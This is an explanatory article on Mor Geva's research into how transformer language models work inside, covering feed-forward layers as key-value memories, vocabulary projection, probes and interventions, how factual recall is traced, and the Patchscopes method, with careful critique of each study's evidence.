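# Mor Geva's research on the inner workings of language models

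## How a language model predicts a word, and how researchers look inside it

Mor Geva is an assistant professor of computer science at Tel Aviv University who studies the inner workings of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. She was previously a postdoctoral researcher at Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI, and has also worked as a research scientist at Google Research. According to her biography for a Cambridge talk, *Actionable Interpretability for AI Safety* (2026), she aims to make models more transparent and efficient, control their operation and improve their reasoning. Her many co-authors include Asma Ghandeharioun and Avi Caciularu, who share first authorship of the paper on Patchscopes, a 2024 method for having a model describe its own internal states in words. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues,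 2026) argues for judging research like hers by what it lets people do. Hadas Orgad is the lead author of that paper, and Geva is the last of the twelve authors listed.

Interpretability research tries to explain the computations inside neural networks. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets a network's parameters from data, and Geva writes in *How AI language models 'think'* that there is then no simple way to know what the model has learned. Asking the model is unreliable because its account of its own reasoning does not always match the computation that produced the answer.

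### From a prompt to a list of probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, which repeatedly take a text and give every possible next word a probability. The model first cuts a prompt, such as "She ordered a cup of", into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here, five short words). It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through the model's layers in order, and each layer changes them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden representation. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 12-layer version represents each token in the prompt with 768 numbers.

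A layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information moves between tokens. At the position of "of", an attention head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. The head mixes the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights, passes the mixture through a matrix, and adds the result to the representation of "of". The word "of" alone is a poor clue to the next word, but a head that puts most of its weight on "cup" adds the information that a drinking vessel came just before. Heads can't use later positions, so the representation of "cup" never contains anything about "of".

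The second part is the feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP. It processes each token's representation separately, so it can use information from "cup" when processing "of" only if the attention heads have already copied that information into the representation of "of".

Each part adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so a hidden representation is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat it as a communication channel that one layer writes to and later layers read from.

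After the last layer, the model multiplies h, the representation at the last position, by an output matrix E. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with h (the products of their matching numbers, added up). A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The model picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts again.

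Because the representation is a sum and multiplication by E is linear, the score of "tea" is also a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) split it into one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward layer and one for the starting vector. Each term shows how many points that component contributed directly. Indirect contributions are not counted, so a head that supplies "cup" to a later feed-forward layer may be indispensable even if its own term is near zero. The sum also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that modern models apply before each part and that most equations in this literature omit for simplicity.

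### What one feed-forward layer adds

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. If the representation has d numbers, a layer's attention part uses about 4d² parameters and its feed-forward part about 8d². Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, a paper that later work dates to 2021, started from this imbalance: most research had gone into attention, and the larger part of the network had little explanation. They wrote the layer, leaving out small constant terms, as

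FF(x) = Σ f(x · k_i) v_i

Here x is the incoming representation. Each k_i is a key, a vector of the same length as x, and the dot product x · k_i measures how well the input matches it. The function f is a simple non-linearity; in the ReLU version it leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result, f(x · k_i), is the coefficient. The layer multiplies the value vector v_i by that coefficient and adds up the products over all i. In the 12-layer GPT-2 each layer has 3,072 such pairs of key and value vector, or 36,864 in the whole model. Many papers use the word "neuron" for a single unit of this kind. (Attention heads have keys and values too, but those are different vectors.)

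A feed-forward layer has almost the same form as a neural memory, an earlier design in which a network looks up stored items by similarity. A neural memory uses softmax to weight its matches, which fixes the total weight, so giving more to one match leaves less for the others. A feed-forward layer does not use softmax, so any number of its key-value pairs can contribute strongly at once.

A toy model with two numbers per token and a three-word vocabulary illustrates the arithmetic. The output vectors, the rows of E, are (1, 0) for "tea", (0.8, 0.2) for "coffee" and (0, 1) for "whose". The representation that reaches the feed-forward layer is (0.2, 0.5). If the model stopped here, "whose" would have the highest score, at 0.5, against 0.26 for "coffee" and 0.2 for "tea".

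Suppose the layer has a single key, (0, 4), with the value vector (1, 0). The match is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, which is positive, so the coefficient is 2. The layer adds 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0) to the representation, which becomes (2.2, 0.5).

| Token | Output vector | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 2.2 | 29% | 53% |
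| coffee | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.26 | 1.86 | 31% | 38% |
| whose | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% | 10% |

One value vector raised the scores of both drinks above that of "whose", because the drinks' output vectors point in nearly the same direction. The score of "whose" did not change; its probability fell only because the drinks' scores rose. The key responds to the second number and the value vector changes the first, so a value vector need not resemble the key that triggers it.

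The example simplifies real cases. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) list a value vector whose favoured tokens include "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another that favours "which", "whose" and "whom". They show that a value vector's effect on a token depends on the product of two numbers. The first is the dot product of the token's output vector with the value vector, which is fixed once training ends. In the toy model it is 1 for "tea", 0.8 for "coffee" and 0 for "whose". The second is the coefficient, which changes with every input but is the same for all tokens. The exponential of their product multiplies the token's probability, before softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With the toy model's coefficient of 2, the multiplier is e², about 7.4, for "tea", e^1.6,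 about 5, for "coffee", and 1 for "whose".

Many newer models compute the coefficient differently. In the gated layers that Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, it is the product of two terms, a "gate" and an "up" term. This product can be clearly negative, and the layer then subtracts the value vector, favouring the tokens at the bottom of the vector's list. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" by subtraction in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The sum in the equation still holds for these models, but a researcher has to check the coefficient's sign.

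### Reading a vector through the vocabulary

The model applies the output matrix E only once, at the very end, but a researcher can apply it earlier. In vocabulary projection, the researcher takes a hidden representation h from any layer, computes softmax(E·h), and looks at which tokens have the highest probabilities. When applied to hidden representations, this technique is also called the logit lens. In the toy model, the top token is "whose" before the feed-forward layer and "tea" after it. In a real model, repeating the procedure at each layer gives a rough record of how a prediction develops.

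Projection also works on value vectors. Projecting (1, 0) ranks "tea" first, then "coffee", then "whose". The probabilities mean little because they depend on a coefficient that the value vector does not include. For example, "tea" gets 46% if the coefficient is 1 and 55% if it is 2. The order is the same for any positive coefficient, so researchers usually work with the ranked list.

The projection is only approximate in early layers. Training shapes E to fit final representations, but it doesn't require a representation from layer 2 to have the same layout. When Geva and colleagues introduced the projection of value vectors in 2020, they called their assumption of a shared layout naive. In the lower ten layers of their 16-layer model, they found almost no match between the words a value vector favoured and the words that followed the texts that activated its key. They suggested that those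 layers may work in a different space.

That explanation now looks too strong, at least for feed-forward layers. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They read the outputs with a different tool, the J-lens, so their result does not show that plain vocabulary projection is reliable. It does make another explanation more plausible, namely that much of what early layers add is about the text so far and becomes a prediction only after later layers process it. Because a projection can return only next-token candidates, the representation at layer 2 may hold plenty of usable information even when its projection is nonsense.

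### Reading, probing and intervening

Vocabulary projection shows which words a vector would favour if the model used it directly, but not whether the model did so on a given input. For example, the toy value vector projects to drinks whatever the prompt, but when the input is (0.2, −0.5), the match with the key is −2, so the coefficient is zero and the vector does not affect the prediction. People also easily find themes in lists of words, so a plausible list is weaker evidence than it seems.

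A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a model's representations contain information about a property the researcher has chosen. For example, a researcher might test whether the representation of "of" still contains information about whether the sentence began with "She" or "He". The researcher runs the model on many sentences of both kinds, saves the representations of "of", labels each one by its sentence's first word, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the representations contain that information. Unlike projection, a probe can detect a property that doesn't correspond to any likely next word.

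A probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Suppose the toy model had a third number, 1 for "She" and −1 for "He", and every key and output vector had a zero in that position. A probe would be right every time, but the third number wouldn't affect any match or score, so setting it to zero would change none of the probabilities.

A model uses a piece of information if its output would have been different had that information been different. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change one thing inside the model, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the outputs. Projections and probes cannot settle the question because they only examine runs in which nothing has been changed.

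The simplest intervention is deletion. Setting the toy layer's coefficient to zero returns the scores to 0.2, 0.26 and 0.5, with "whose" highest, so the layer's contribution decided the prediction on this input. *Mor Geva*, the ACL Anthology's list of her papers, includes work that intervenes on a larger scale. That work identifies directions in a model's representations that are linked to unanswerable questions. Adding or deleting those directions controlled whether the model declined to answer.

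Deletion can leave behind a vector unlike any that the model normally produces, and the output may change for that reason alone. Patching reduces this problem by replacing a hidden representation with one from another run. For example, a researcher can run the model on "She ordered a slice of" and save the representation of "slice" at layer 5, then run it on "She ordered a cup of" and replace the representation of "cup" at the same layer with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "tea" towards "cake", the saved representation carried information that the later computation depended on. If the same swap at layer 10 has no effect, attention heads had probably already copied the relevant information to the last position. Repeating the swap layer by layer shows roughly where the transfer happens. Geva's 2023 work on factual recall relies on a related intervention, attention knockout, which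 leaves the vectors in place and blocks one position from attending to another.

Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A neuron can therefore help the model recall a fact even if deleting it alone changes nothing, which makes a missing effect harder to interpret than a clear one.

Positive results can mislead too. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out that probes, and even causal analyses, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They propose treating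 an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. An obvious alternative to try is an untrained copy of the same network. If the method finds an equally convincing mechanism there, the finding is little evidence of what the trained model learned.

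## What feed-forward layers store and how a fact is recalled

The equation for a feed-forward layer holds for any parameters, even random ones, so it cannot show whether the keys detect anything in particular or whether the value vectors hold anything a person would recognise. Geva's papers from 2021 and 2022 examined whether they do, and her 2023 paper traced how a model uses the stored content to complete a factual statement.

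### Keys and the texts that match them

In 2021 Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in total, and ran the model on every sentence in its training data. Each sentence yields one prefix per word, so "I love dogs" gives "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each key, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest coefficients, and a graduate student in language processing looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students called a pattern shallow if the prefixes shared wording, such as the same last word, and semantic if they shared a topic.

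The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where one key in layer 1 responded to prefixes ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one key responded to prefixes that were all about television shows but shared no obvious wording. In a further test on 1,600 keys, which did not need human judgement, the researchers deleted one word from each prefix and measured how much the coefficient changed. Deleting the last word changed the coefficient less in the upper layers, as expected if keys there respond more to topic than to wording.

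These prefixes are extreme cases, though. On a typical input, 10% to 50% of a layer's keys have a non-zero coefficient, so each key is active on many texts that no student saw. Three prefixes out of 25 is also a low threshold, and the students did not label prefixes selected by random vectors for comparison. The study is good evidence of what a key responds to most strongly, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves on other inputs.

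The other half of the 2021 claim was that each value vector favours the words likely to follow its key's pattern. To test this, the researchers took the prefix with the highest coefficient for each key and checked whether the word that came next was the top word in the value vector's vocabulary projection. The agreement rate was near zero in the lower ten layers but rose from layer 11 onward, reaching 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word drawn at random.

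Even at the peak, more than 96% of value vectors favoured a different word from the one that came next. The test is strict, since a value vector that favours "coffee" fails if the next word was "tea". The random baseline is too easy to beat, because it assumes uniform guessing over about 268,000 words. A value vector that favoured "the" would beat it whatever its key detected. Pairing each value vector with some other key's prefix would have been a fairer comparison. The figure supports a link between some upper-layer keys and their value vectors, but not the idea that the layer is a table with the right next word stored beside each pattern.

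The clearest cases are among the 100 value vectors whose projections put the most probability on one word, nearly all of them in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of these, the top word followed at least one of the key's top 50 prefixes. One value vector's top word was "part", which followed 92% of its key's prefixes, including one that ended "owing in large". Another's top word was "jail", which followed 4% of its key's prefixes.

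A single key-value pair rarely determines a layer's output. In at least 68% of examples, the top word of the layer's output differed from the top word of every value vector in the layer. When adding this output changed the top word of the hidden representation, the new top word was usually a third word, different from both the previous top word and the layer's own. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the layer might work as a "veto", lowering the top word's score so that another word could replace it.

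### From next words to concepts

The 2022 paper describes what is stored more loosely, as a concept rather than a next word. Geva and colleagues projected 160 value vectors from the same 16-layer model, which they call WikiLM, and 120 from the 12-layer GPT-2. Annotators saw the top 30 tokens for each vector, without surrounding text, and looked for themes shared by at least four tokens. They also did this for random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones.

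The annotators matched 55.1% of the value vectors' top tokens to a concept in WikiLM, against 22.7% for the random vectors. In GPT-2, they matched about 37% and 16%. The gap is wider than these totals suggest, because WikiLM's vocabulary is full of names, "names" counted as a concept, and every match among its random vectors was to that concept. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the value vectors' tokens belonged to a semantic concept, against 4% for the random vectors.

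Unlike the 2021 agreement rate, these results hold in the lower layers too. A value vector there can favour a coherent group of words even if those words do not follow the texts that activate its key. But many tokens fitted no concept, and whole layer outputs were harder to interpret than individual value vectors. Excluding stop words and punctuation, annotators matched only 19.7% of the outputs' top tokens to a concept in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2, less than for random vectors. Later layers receive the whole output, so a readable list of top tokens for each value vector does not yet explain the effect of the combined output.

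The researchers also tested the veto idea, this time on a 24-layer GPT-2. For 2,000 texts, they took the ten largest contributions in each layer and computed how many points each added to a token's score. When the model's eventual answer rose to first place and stayed there, the mean contribution to its score was +1.3 and the largest averaged +8.5. When a token lost first place, the mean was only +0.1, and the largest increase (4.0) was about the same size as the largest decrease (−3.6). The contrast was similar but smaller in WikiLM. Tokens mostly lose the lead because others overtake them, as the drinks overtook "whose" in the toy model.

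In the last two or three layers, a few value vectors do act somewhat like a veto, sharply lowering the leading token's score. They make up less than 2% of the total and are active mostly on inputs of three tokens or fewer, or where the next token is easy to guess. The test also leaves out thousands of smaller contributions in each layer, and many small reductions could add up. Promotion is therefore the better description of the largest contributions, but perhaps not of everything a layer does.

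### Whether a neuron is the right unit

A single neuron can be the wrong unit to study even when its list is readable. One key in layer 5 of the 2021 model responded both to prefixes ending in "press", whether the word referred to pressing a button or to a press conference, and to other text about news. The 2022 paper acknowledged that value vectors might also take on new meanings in combination. Labelling neurons one at a time will mislead if one neuron takes part in several concepts and one concept needs several neurons.

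Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of directions, called features, and rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. However, the features are part of the autoencoder rather than the model, and their weighted sums only approximate the model's vectors.

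Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the extra network is worth having. In one of their measures, a language model summarises the texts that activate a feature, then uses the summary to predict which new texts will activate it. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, autoencoder features scored 0.78 and ordinary neurons 0.71. Keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77. But a network with random parameters scored 0.68, so the measure barely separates trained neurons from untrained ones, a problem Méloux and colleagues warned about.

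Both kinds of feature did worse when a person judged them. One of the paper's authors rated 50 of each without knowing their origin, and could not interpret 36 of the neurons or 35 of the autoencoder features. The 2021 study found a pattern for every key, but its standard was looser. It counted a pattern that appeared in three of 25 prefixes, whereas here the rater wanted a clear pattern across ten texts.

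Ye and colleagues also compared the neurons with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Only 5.7% of the neurons had a close match among the transcoder's features. The comparison does not show whether the transcoder split the neurons' mixed contents into simpler pieces or learned features that the model does not use.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, took a middle course, with groups of neurons as the unit. They record a layer's coefficients for many tokens in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and look for two smaller matrices whose product approximates it:

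A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted group of neurons that tend to be active together. Y gives how strongly each feature is present at each token, and its entries cannot be negative, so features can only add to one another. The method keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z. The sum of the neurons' value vectors, scaled by those weights, is the direction that the feature adds to the hidden representation.

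The researchers then tested whether the groups affect what a model writes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B the opening "I think that", amplified one feature at a time, and had another language model grade whether the continuation expressed the feature's concept and still read fluently. The neuron groups beat published sparse autoencoders in every layer tested, and they also beat an autoencoder trained on the same data with the same number of features. The groups and the published autoencoders were about equally good at detecting concepts in text.

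The weekday features show how such groups fit together. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by all seven day features raised the score of every day's name by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying the neurons exclusive to Thursday raised "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered most of the others. Tuesday's exclusive neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered the other days by 2.2 to 3.3. Some neurons therefore seem to separate close alternatives mainly by suppression, which the 2022 promotion account hardly allows for.

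Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 features per layer, while published autoencoders have tens of thousands. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced circuits, the sets of components behind a particular behaviour, and found that circuits made of neurons performed as well as equally sparse circuits made of autoencoder features. So a neuron may be a usable unit for tracing a computation even when nobody can give it a single label.

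### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

The studies so far describe what a layer contains, but not how a model gets from a question to a particular answer. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct continuation is "Apple". Here "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" expresses the relation, and "Apple" is the attribute. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Their account therefore covers successful recall and does not show which step fails when a model gets a fact wrong.

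The model makes its prediction at the last position, "by", so information about Beats Music has to reach that position through attention. The researchers use attention knockout to find out when this happens. Before an attention head turns its scores into weights, they set the score for a chosen position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. They do this for every head in several neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), because information blocked in only one layer could still move in the next. They measure how much the probability of the correct answer falls.

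Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut that probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other positions, which express the relation, in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before the information about the subject. Part of the drop occurs because GPT models depend heavily on the first position in a text, whatever token is there. When the researchers left that position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%, but blocking the relation still had its largest effect in earlier layers than blocking the subject did.

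Before that transfer, the early layers build up the representation of the subject's last token, "Music", in a process the paper calls subject enrichment. At "Music", the model has no access to later words, including those about ownership, so it would have to collect facts about Beats Music in general. One of the value vectors contributing most to this representation in layer 20 of GPT-2 favours "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud".

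To measure enrichment, the researchers defined the attributes rate. They projected the subject's representation onto the vocabulary, took the top 50 tokens, and calculated the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject, after removing common words. At the subject's last token, the rate climbed through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's starting vectors had a rate of 4.1% in GPT-2, so the layers add most of the related tokens. Cancelling the updates from ten consecutive early feed-forward layers cut the rate by about 88%, whereas cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

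The attributes rate is a rough measure, because a word can appear in an article about a company without being a fact about it, and vocabulary projection is least reliable in the early layers. The cancellation result is stronger evidence, because it compares the same measurement with and without the feed-forward updates. But it does not show that every early layer matters. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that a subject's representation must pass through for the model to recall a given attribute. Most layers were unnecessary, and several different sets, in different parts of the network, could each support recall.

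In the last step, attention heads extract the attribute from the enriched subject. The researchers projected what each attention layer added at the last position and counted an extraction when the top token matched the model's final answer. The table gives the share of prompts with an extraction in at least one layer.

| Source of the update to the last position | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
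| Attention, subject positions blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, non-subject positions blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Feed-forward layers | 31.3% | 41% |

Attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent token. At extraction, the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's projection, but first in the attention update. Replacing the subject's representation with one from an early layer reduced extraction by up to half, so the heads depend on enrichment.

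Attention heads also seem to store some of the knowledge, rather than only moving facts stored in feed-forward layers. Each head has a matrix that transforms whatever it copies, and for a given input token, that matrix favours certain output tokens. For "iPod", one head in layer 37 of GPT-2 has "Apple" among its top tokens. The researchers found a match of this kind for 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J.

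### A lookup or a sum

In nearly a third of GPT-2's correct answers, no attention layer had the answer as its top token. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) offers an explanation, which is that the right answer can have the highest total score without ranking first in any single component. The paper illustrates this with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. The network adds one point if the number is divisible by 2, adds one if it is divisible by 3, and always subtracts 1.5, so a number scores above zero only if it passes both checks.

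For a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found heads that read mainly the subject and promote things connected with the Colosseum, including "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads read mainly the relation and promote many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain", largely regardless of the subject. Some heads do both, and feed-forward layers at the last position also promote countries in general. All of these sources promote "Italy", while only some promote each competing answer. The heads that read the subject can also promote irrelevant answers, as when one promotes "basketball" for a prompt that asks which country Michael Jordan is from.

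The additive account differs from the 2023 account in how the model selects an attribute. Geva and colleagues propose that the last position uses the relation as a query to pick one attribute out of the subject. In the additive account, some heads ignore the relation, and the selection happens when the heads' outputs are added together. Attention knockout can't distinguish the two accounts, because blocking the relation should hurt the prediction under both. The extraction rate can't either, since it measures the combined output of all the heads in a layer, which may already be such a sum. Chughtai and colleagues have more detailed evidence because they examined individual heads, but they used a small, hand-written set of prompts and mostly one model, Pythia-2.8b. They also counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten. Preliminary results suggested that the relation heads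 depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Models outside the GPT family

GPT-2 and GPT-J are older designs. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of analysis on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* In one test, they added noise to the subject's starting vectors, which damages recall, and then restored the output of one component at a time. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early feed-forward layers helped most. In Alibaba's Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect.

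In another test, by contrast, feed-forward layers seemed to matter more than attention. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's representation but left one component damaged. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, damaging the most important attention layer reduced the benefit of restoration by only 8%, against 84% for the most important feed-forward layer. They argue that information can bypass a damaged attention layer, so this test understates the role of attention. When they instead cancelled the updates from five consecutive layers to the subject's last token, early attention did matter in most Qwen models. It also mattered in Llama-3.2-3B, so the difference does not match model family exactly.

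The tests don't fully support the paper's conclusion that Qwen models store many facts in early attention layers. Attention also combines the tokens of a name. Without it, the representation of "Music" in "Beats Music" would contain nothing about "Beats". Cancelling early attention could therefore stop a model from identifying the subject even if every fact about it were stored in the feed-forward layers. Choe and colleagues explored whether the difference between models comes from how they split names into tokens or from some feature of their design, but the cause is still unclear.

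## Patchscopes: having a model describe its own hidden representations

Much of the evidence for subject enrichment comes from vocabulary projection, which returns only single tokens. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024), with Geva as last author, proposed moving a hidden representation into a new prompt and having a language model turn it into ordinary text.

### Source, target and four steps

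A Patchscope has a source and a target. The source is a prompt, a position in that prompt, a model and a layer, which together pick out one hidden representation, h. The target is another prompt, a position in it, a mapping function f, a model and a layer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the representation of "States", in a sentence about the United States, gives access to the country's largest city. There are four steps:

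1. Run the source model on the sentence and save h, the representation of "States" at the source layer.
2. Apply f to h. If the source and target models are the same, f usually leaves h unchanged.
3. Run the target model on "The largest city in x" as far as the target layer.
4. Replace the representation of "x" at that layer with f(h), run the remaining layers, and let the model continue the text.

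Several older methods are special cases of Patchscopes. If the target layer is the last one, no layers remain to combine the vector with the rest of the target prompt, so the prompt has no effect and the result is a vocabulary projection of f(h). If f leaves h unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the tuned lens, f is an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) that researchers fit beforehand to make representations from a given layer resemble final ones. Causal tracing adds noise to a prompt and then restores a clean representation, so its target prompt is a noisy copy of the source prompt.

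| Method | Target prompt | Mapping function | Target layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Any | None | Last |
| Tuned lens | Any | Learned affine map | Last |
| Causal tracing | Source prompt plus noise | None | Same as source |
| Entity description | Three names with descriptions, then "x" | None | Same as source |

The last row is one of the new configurations, which use a target prompt written to draw out a particular kind of information. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the patch can add information of their own. The new prompt separates the vector from its original context, so nothing else from the source prompt can enter. But a correct answer shows only that the target model can produce the answer from the vector, not that the vector contained it.

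### From a country to a princess

The entity-description Patchscope tracks how a model resolves a name to a particular person or thing. The target prompt begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", adds a similar entry for Samsung, and ends with "x". The source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales". The researchers took the representation of its last token from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, a chatbot model built on Meta's LLaMA, and replaced the representation of "x" at the same layer with each one.

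| Layer | Text the model generated |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King)" |
| 6 | Diana, by name, with her dates, her marriage to Prince Charles and her humanitarian work |

In the first three layers, the vector produces only a description of Wales. Attention then brings in information from earlier tokens, first "Princess" and finally "Diana". The target prompt mentions none of these words, so the vector must have carried something that distinguishes a princess from a country. It did not necessarily carry information about her humanitarian work, since a model given only the name could add that from its own parameters. The model might even have guessed "Diana" from "Princess of Wales".

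Descriptions from later layers can mislead in another way. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna first described a type of pasta (apparently completing "ton" as "rigatoni"), then the hotel chain, then the socialite, but at layer 7 it generated "Placeholder for a variable or concept". By then, the target model had already processed the placeholder "x" as an ordinary "x" for several layers, and the tokens it generates can attend to those unpatched representations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. A bad description at layer 7 is therefore not evidence that the vector no longer represents Paris Hilton.

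The researchers also tested 200 very popular and 200 obscure names, scoring each description by its word overlap with Wikipedia's. Overlap rose over roughly the first five layers and then slowly fell, perhaps because of contamination. It was much lower for obscure names. Patching representations from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna into the 13-billion-parameter version generally improved the descriptions. This was less useful in the Pythia family, where the smaller model already produced better descriptions.

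### Predictions and attributes

The researchers tested how early a model determines its next token, using a target prompt that repeats random tokens in the form "a → a; b → b; x". The patched vector should make the model repeat whatever token the vector encodes. They compared this method with the logit lens and the tuned lens on 2,000 text samples in LLaMA 2, Vicuna, GPT-J and Pythia. From layer 10 upward, the Patchscope matched the model's eventual prediction more often in all four models, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, it did as well as the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens.

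The comparison is uneven, as the paper acknowledges, because the Patchscope runs the remaining layers and both lenses skip them. In a 40-layer model, the Patchscope puts a vector from layer 10 through 30 more layers. So the result is better evidence that little of the remaining processing needs the original prompt than that the vector is readable at layer 10.

The attribute experiment used GPT-J and prompts like "The largest city in x". It compared the Patchscope with a probe trained separately for each layer. Of the 12 kinds of fact tested, the Patchscope was significantly more accurate on six and the probe on one. Some gaps were large, such as 47.8% against 5.0% for a company's chief executive and 63.8% against 5.1% for the country a food comes from.

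Several choices in the scoring favour the Patchscope, though. It counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens for any target layer, which in GPT-J means 28 attempts, while the probe gets one. That helps most when there are few possible answers, as with whether a substance is a solid, liquid or gas (91.9% against 73.8%). When there are many, the probe is at a disadvantage because it can only give answers from its training examples, and half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples in total. A chief executive rarely runs two companies, so when the probe is tested on a new company, the right name is usually missing from its training examples. The significance test also treats each layer as a separate measurement, even though the same examples recur in every layer.

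A Patchscope is more convenient than a probe when labelled data are scarce. It needs no training and isn't limited to a fixed list of answers. It is unclear how much more accurate a Patchscope would be than a well-trained probe if it had only one attempt per question.

### Why two-step recall fails

A model can correctly identify Microsoft as the creator of Visual Basic and Satya Nadella as the head of Microsoft, yet fail to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to repair such failures in Vicuna 13B. They took the representation at the end of the prompt, which should by then encode Microsoft, and patched it over the representation at "of", just before "the company". They also blocked attention between the two halves of the prompt. The model then only had to complete something like "The current CEO of Microsoft".

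This gave 50% accuracy, against 19.57% for the unaided model and 35.71% when the prompt included "Let's think step by step." The test had 46 questions, so the Patchscope got 23 right and the unaided model got nine. The step-by-step baseline may have been scored on a different number of questions, because 35.71% fits 15 out of 42 but no score out of 46 (16 correct answers make 34.78% and 17 make 36.96%). That baseline also had to reach its answer within 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

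The Patchscope's answer again counted as correct if any pair of source and target layers produced it, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 such pairs. Of the 46 questions, 33 start from a food and ask about its country of origin, so trying many pairs could sometimes produce the right country by luck. A useful control would run the same search with a vector from an unrelated question. The paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept rather than a rival to step-by-step prompting, and states that it relied on knowing where to split each question.

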